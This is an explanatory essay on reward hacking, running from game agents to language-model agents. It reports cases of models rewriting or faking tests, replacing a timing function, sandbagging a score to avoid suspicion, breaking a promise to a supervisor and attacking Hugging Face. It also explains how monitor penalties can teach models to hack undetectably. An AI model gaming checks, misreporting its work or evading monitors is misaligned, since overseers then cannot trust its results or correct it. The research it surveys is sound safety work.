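The boat race also has two policies with equal rewards, but there the reward is at fault, because the shuffling boat keeps earning full points while failing at the task. The CoinRun agent did what its designers wanted during training and stopped earning the reward when the levels changed, so comparing the reward with a true measure during training would not reveal the problem. To find it, the designers have to test the agent on levels where the coin is not at the end. They can fix it by varying the coin's position in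 training, without changing the reward. OpenAI described a similar risk when it warned that an agent trained on many racing games might learn the wrong lesson about driving off the road.

CoinRun also weakens one argument for learned reward models. Leike, Krueger and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for, and so whether its intentions match the user's. In CoinRun, the reward function was correct and easy to understand, but researchers couldn't tell from it which of the two policies the agent had learned.

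Their paper separates two easily confused questions: whether the reward model matches the user's wishes, and whether the policy matches the reward model. The frozen Atari reward models did not match the user's wishes, since agents earned high predicted rewards for poor play. In CoinRun, the policy did not match the reward, although that reward came from a written rule instead of a learned model.

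### Eight cases under four schemes

The table applies four of the classifications to eight cases. It uses the broad meaning of tampering:

| Case | Source in *Concrete Problems* | Gaming or tampering | Cause in Krakovna and colleagues' list | Flaw in Dharna and colleagues' terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat circles in a lagoon | Goodhart's law | Gaming | Shaping reward | Reward |
| Robot hand blocks the camera's view | Partially observed goal | Gaming | Human feedback | Reward |
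| Private Eye agent exploits a frozen reward model | Abstract reward | Gaming | Poor generalisation | Reward |
| Q\*bert agent triggers a flood of points | Complicated system | Tampering | Simulator bug | Environment |
| Doom controller suppresses fireballs in a learned model | No clear match | Neither | Simulator bug | Environment |
| StarCraft II units leave the control zone | Complicated system | Neither | Simulator bug | Environment |
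| NetHack agent hallucinates the Oracle | Partially observed goal | Tampering | Incomplete outcome | Reward or environment |
| o3 replaces the timing function | Environmental embedding | Tampering | Reward tampering | Environment |

Krakovna and colleagues classified the first two cases. Dharna and colleagues classified those two as well as the Doom and StarCraft II cases. The other classifications are based on the published definitions, and some are debatable.

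The Doom and StarCraft II cases do not fit naturally into the division between gaming and tampering. Surviving and winning were the right things to reward, and the agents did not interfere with how the reward was computed. The faults were in the surrounding software. Calling the CoastRunners points a shaping reward is also doubtful, since they were the game's own score.

The StarCraft II case shows that a failure's classification can depend on how it was repaired. Dharna and colleagues list it as an environment flaw because SMAC's designers repaired the boundary of the control area. They say they would have listed the same behaviour as a reward flaw if the designers had instead penalised agents for letting the built-in AI take control.

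Other cases are also hard to classify. The hide-and-seek team added both walls and a penalty to stop hiders from running away forever, and Dharna and colleagues say the case could have gone under either heading. They list the robot hand as a reward flaw, although OpenAI solved that problem by adding visual cues to the scene. In NetHack, researchers changed the success check so that it no longer counted hallucinations. This looks like repairing a reward flaw because the check produced the reward, but the check is also part of the game software. Dharna and colleagues avoid the choice by placing the case in a separate group for systems that use large pretrained models.

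The classes could be made more stable by sorting failures according to whether the reward correctly recorded the intended outcome, regardless of what the designers later changed. The answer would still depend on how the designers describe that outcome. In the StarCraft II case, the reward was correct if they only wanted the battle won, which puts the flaw in the environment, but it was incomplete if they wanted the agents to win by their own decisions. The two classes are therefore more useful for comparing possible repairs than for counting how often each kind of flaw occurs.

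### What the catalogues can show

Most of the well-known cases reached a wider audience through catalogues. Krakovna's list started in April 2018 with 30 examples from earlier lists and grew to around 60 by April 2020 through submissions to an online form. Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers in evolutionary computing and artificial life. They first released the collection in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2020. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues extended that work to other kinds of machine learning, with 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers.

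The catalogues are good evidence that these failures happen with many algorithms and in many settings. Blaming the designers for not closing a loophole is less convincing when there are 60 cases, many of which surprised experienced researchers, than when there is only one.

They can't show how common the failures are, because they don't count the projects in which nothing went wrong. Sixty cases would be 6% of 1,000 projects but only 0.06% of 100,000. The number of entries also depends on how many failures somebody notices and thinks worth reporting:

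entries = projects × failure rate × chance that someone notices × chance that someone reports it

Suppose that in 1,000 projects, 10 agents do something spectacular and 200 get a few extra points in a dull way. If half of the spectacular cases reach a catalogue but only 1% of the dull ones do, the catalogue will contain five spectacular cases and two dull ones, even though dull failures are 20 times as common.

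Dharna and colleagues published a call for stories in which AI surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. They also approached researchers who had told them such stories before, for instance over drinks at a conference. Their collection has six cases under reward flaws and six under environment flaws, but because they selected for surprise, the counts don't show which kind occurs more often.

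The quality of the evidence varies too. Dharna and colleagues count 16 of their cases as new first-hand accounts and took the other 10 from public sources such as papers, interviews and blog posts. They list the source of every case and contacted some of the researchers to check details, which makes their collection easier to verify than a list of short summaries. A first-hand account can still lack detail, like the one about recharging shields in StarCraft II. Retellings also add errors, such as calling CoastRunners an Atari game or describing the deaths in Bubble Bobble as deliberate.

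The labels given to incidents can be less reliable than the accounts of what happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, lists the CoastRunners experiment as Incident 65. One classification reasonably describes the problem as a mismatch with the designers' intentions. Another, applied by a machine, files it under AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and dates the risk to after deployment. But the boat was pursuing the score that OpenAI had given it, in a research experiment that OpenAI never deployed. A count based on the machine's labels would wrongly include it as a deployed system with its own goals.

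To estimate a rate, researchers must choose the games or tasks before they know the results. Toromanoff and colleagues came close to such an estimate with their 61 Atari games, but they did not search systematically for exploits other than loops, so even their count of five games is closer to a minimum than to a reliable rate.

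## Which findings about game agents hold for language-model agents

Lessons from game-playing agents may not carry over to language-model agents, which start a task with broad knowledge of software and of how people cheat, and which use a single model for many kinds of work. Neither was true of the agents that played Atari or StarCraft II. Dharna and colleagues argue, however, that large pretrained models have not resolved the failures seen in games and can make them worse. The evidence for this is stronger for some failures than for others.

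### Stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents hack their rewards more. They used simulations of highway traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin treatment for diabetes, as well as the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the goal by a different quantity, and one covered only part of a road network. The researchers then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest networks 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and recorded the true reward separately:

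| Setting | Intended goal | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger agents | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
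| Epidemic | Balance health, economic and political costs | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Score points while moving smoothly | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Low expected cost of treatment | Rewards low medical risk | Yes | No |

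In four cases the agents switched to a different strategy above a certain size, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. In one of them, the agent controls a car that has to join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller agents merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that nobody had to brake for it. With invented figures for 20 highway cars, one ramp car, a two-kilometre drive and a ten-minute simulation, the effect is as follows:

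| | Highway cars | Ramp car | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20.0 m/s | 100 seconds |
| Ramp car stops | 22 m/s | 0 m/s | 21.0 m/s | At least 115 seconds |

In the epidemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions before many people were ill. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward also counted the political cost of restrictions that seem unnecessary.

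The diabetes result depends more on the choice of true reward. Larger agents lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. A patient who cared most about safety might prefer the larger agent's treatment.

Making agents larger did not always lower the true reward. In one Riverraid test, agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better and scored points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

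Other kinds of capability gave similar results. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose and then fell during training. Finer control of the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

A designer would have had little warning of these failures, because the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, usually a smaller agent known to behave acceptably. In situations that the new agent reaches, the detector measures how far the two agents' action probabilities differ. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, with 50% for guessing. One detector averages the differences over an episode, and the other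 uses the gap between the largest and smallest:

| Task | Average difference (Jensen-Shannon) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 88.1% |

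Neither detector works on every task, and the samples are small. The epidemic task has 6 bad policies and 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so one misplaced policy can change the result by up to 17 percentage points. A policy can also differ from the trusted one because it is better.

Among the language models of 2026, more capable models don't always hack more. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks in Thaman's benchmark and exploited none of the standard ones, and GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target in OpenAI's test. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reports on its page *Scheming research* that visible misbehaviour is falling in leading models. Apollo asks whether the models are becoming aligned or just better at doing whatever they predict their grader will reward.

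These low rates don't contradict the findings of Pan and colleagues, who kept the flawed reward fixed while they enlarged the agent. Developers change the rewards, the tests and the rest of the training from one language model to the next.

Greater capability can also reduce hacking, because a model that solves more tasks correctly earns more reward without it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming puzzles and let them rewrite the function that ran the tests. On medium and hard puzzles, both models ended up rewriting the tests. On easier ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving the puzzles without hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B, which found fewer correct solutions, still turned to hacking. Both models started hacking sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each round of training.

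The training method helps to explain this. It compares each attempt's reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a group of attempts, and reinforces the attempt in proportion to

A = (r − μ) / σ

A correct solution or a working hack earns 3.5 points, and code that runs but fails the tests earns 0.5. If 90% of the attempts in a group solve the puzzle honestly, the mean reward (μ) is 3.2 and the standard deviation (σ) is 0.9, so a rare hack has an advantage (A) of about 0.3. If only 10% do, μ is 0.8 and the same hack has an A of 3. Hack rates rose for most models in Roth and colleagues' harder text games, which fits the same pattern.

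### Repaired rewards

Game agents sometimes found a new loophole after one was closed. When Saunders and colleagues' Blocker stopped the Road Runner agent from dying in the usual way, the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. But Whidden's Pokémon agent went on to explore once moving flowers no longer brought it reward.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models and uncover bad behaviour. They first tried a score for how concerning the findings were, and a yes-or-no reward for identifying a behaviour planted in the model under investigation. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They later found a reward that worked better.

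They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, a method that was harder to exploit. To keep false alarms rare, they also had to include models with nothing planted in them. The resulting auditor, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Penalties can make the problem harder to see. Developers often use a monitor to flag hacks during training and subtract points for them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point and detection costs 2:

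| Strategy | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work that succeeds half the time | – | 0.5 |
| Obvious hack | 90% | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 |
| Subtle hack | 5% | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

The penalty removes the obvious hack and leaves the subtle one as the best-paid strategy.

Models rarely exploited Thaman's hardened graders, but this is weak evidence against the pattern because those models had finished training. Unlike the Road Runner agent, they had no chance to adapt to the repairs over many episodes. A repaired grader may therefore be enough for a benchmark and still fail when developers train a model on it.

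Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT that avoids the penalty. When the monitor flags a hack, training changes only a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete afterwards. In their experiments, this also prevented some hacks that the monitor could not detect, presumably because the separate parameters had learned a general tendency to hack. They tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

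### Knowing that a shortcut is unwanted

The CoastRunners boat had no information about what its designers wanted apart from the score. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research uses it to separate reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Doesn't reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
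|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Solves a coding task without considering the score | Avoids faking the tests because a grader would probably notice |
| Hacks the reward | Circles in the lagoon | Fakes the tests because that would score higher |

Some language models clearly belong in the bottom right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of o3 from late in its training for a random odd number. A stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. They also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model that had obtained the correct answers without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

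Some agents on *BAITBENCH* similarly questioned their own method and submitted the program anyway.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal every case in which it acts to please the grader. On tests designed to elicit this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, the model acted to please the grader without writing about the grader.

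Wu and Tang looked for evidence in the internal activity of their two small models. They took pairs of sentences that differed in one idea, such as whether someone takes a shortcut, and averaged the differences in activity to get a pattern for each idea. They then compared these patterns with the activity during coding. The shortcut pattern separated hacks from other attempts with 97% accuracy on the measure used for Pan and colleagues' detectors, while unrelated patterns such as verbosity scored between 51% and 57%. The patterns for deception and for awareness of evaluation tracked hacking less closely, so the models may have represented rewriting the tests more as a shortcut than as a way to mislead anyone.

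Yudkowsky (2026), a longtime writer on AI risk, has another explanation for models that agree with a rule and then break it. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, he argues that the part of a model that talks to the user does not control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely wanted good relations while Berlin was preparing to invade. This is a hypothesis based on his own use of two models. If it is right, a model's promise to follow a rule is weak evidence that the model will follow it.

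This limits what instructions can do. An instruction helps if the agent lacked information about what the user wants. Offering an acceptable alternative also helps, as Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt did by telling agents to stop and explain the flaw. But the validity rule in *BAITBENCH* reduced hacking only slightly, even though it described the shortcuts that agents went on to use. When a model already has the information that a shortcut is invalid, developers have to remove access to the shortcut or change what training rewards.

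### Trial and error, or a plan

Game agents usually found exploits by accident and then repeated them because they earned reward. The hide-and-seek seekers needed about 380 million episodes to discover box surfing. If an Atari exploit takes ten exact moves, with 18 possible actions at each step, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion tries. Murphy's program found the Tetris pause in a single run, but only by trying huge numbers of inputs.

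A language model can read the relevant files and work out a shortcut in one attempt, as o3 did when it copied the answers to a log search with two commands. Meinke draws a stronger conclusion from the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that training had surely never rewarded breaking into that company, so the models must have derived the attack from a general pursuit of high scores. His claim about training is convincing, but the models might instead have generalised from a habit of pushing past obstacles, which doesn't require any thought about reward.

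Trial and error still matters for language models during training. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the very first steps, so they didn't have to discover the idea, but they wrote new tests that their own solutions could not pass. After about 10 training steps they mostly went back to legitimate attempts, and after about 25 they returned to hacking by replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail. The same three phases appeared in all five repetitions for both models.

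Developers could catch the boat's exploit as it became common during training, but they can't rely on catching every language-model exploit this way. A model may first use an exploit on a real task, and its ability to find one comes partly from the same reasoning that makes it useful.

### Hacking that spreads

The policy that learned to circle a lagoon in CoastRunners can only play that game, but a language model uses the same weights for coding, research and conversation, so a habit learned in one kind of task can affect the others.

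MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to hack rewards in coding training also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to those rewards, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the reward hacking as the cause of the wider misalignment. Hu and colleagues list research sabotage among the behaviours that reward hacking may lead to.

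Inoculation prompting reduced the spread. In this technique, researchers change the training prompt to tell the model that the hack is acceptable in this setting. The model is still rewarded for hacking, but no longer for disobeying its instructions, so training does less to teach it that breaking rules brings reward. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy and cite a 2026 study in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in new situations. The technique also leaves the original hack in place.

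Good behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training did not cover.

### Siding with the grader

This spread may occur partly because training teaches a model to look for what its grader rewards, which is useful in almost any task. This is hard to test, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

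Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks and compared how often they used comprehensions. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

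grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when the leadership wants them

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both sets of preferences has a gap of zero. Using two opposed copies also cancels the effect of having read a lot about comprehensions.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed comparatively flat when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, so the change was specific to graders.

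A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two gaps is too large to be explained by chance in the trials, since each rate comes from about 300 of them. The late version broke its promise almost as often before it had read any documents, so the documents about honest graders changed its behaviour most.

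Learning to hack also made models more sensitive to graders. The average gap on comprehensions was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained the same way changed much less, but it had also learned to hack less thoroughly.

The result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

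*Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy mathematical model, offers the plausible hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such hypotheses.

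A simplified example shows why variety could matter. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, with a starting weight of 1, and a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, with a starting weight of 0.001. Every rewarded use raises a weight by 1%, and training lasts 1,000 episodes. Each habit grows only on its own kind of task, while the general strategy grows on all of them:

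| Kinds of task | Episodes for each habit | Final weight of each habit | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 21 |
| 2 | 500 | 145 | 21 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 21 |

With ten kinds of task, the general strategy overtakes the habits even though it started a thousand times weaker. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start. The example in the table assumes that the general strategy works about equally well on every kind of task, which may not hold for a weak model that often guesses wrong about its grader.

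### Whether reward becomes the goal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, but doesn't necessarily become what the agent pursues. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of an agent rewarded for picking up trash. The agent may learn to grab whenever trash appears in the middle of its view, a rule that earns reward but doesn't refer to it.

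The argument fits the game agents well. The lagoon boat learned when to turn, and nothing in its training required it to represent a score. The argument also fits some language-model hacks, such as Højmark and colleagues' example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about how anyone will grade it.

The o3 results are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the argument, that trained agents never care about reward. A model that knows what a grader is can think about what the grader would reward, and if that thought leads to rewarded actions, training strengthens it like any other computation. Turner's mechanism can therefore produce reward-seeking in a language model, although it could not in the boat agent.

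Researchers disagree about how far this has gone. Meinke writes that current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes their pursuit of scores as "somewhat incoherent", though increasingly similar to a motive to do well in training and evaluations. Redwood's more cautious description fits the evidence better, given the negative result on Olmo and the differences between tests of o3.

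The grader gap also can't show what a model's final goal is. A model might follow the grader because approval is its goal, or because approval protects another goal, for instance by making developers less likely to modify the model. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since both produce the same behaviour while a grader is present.
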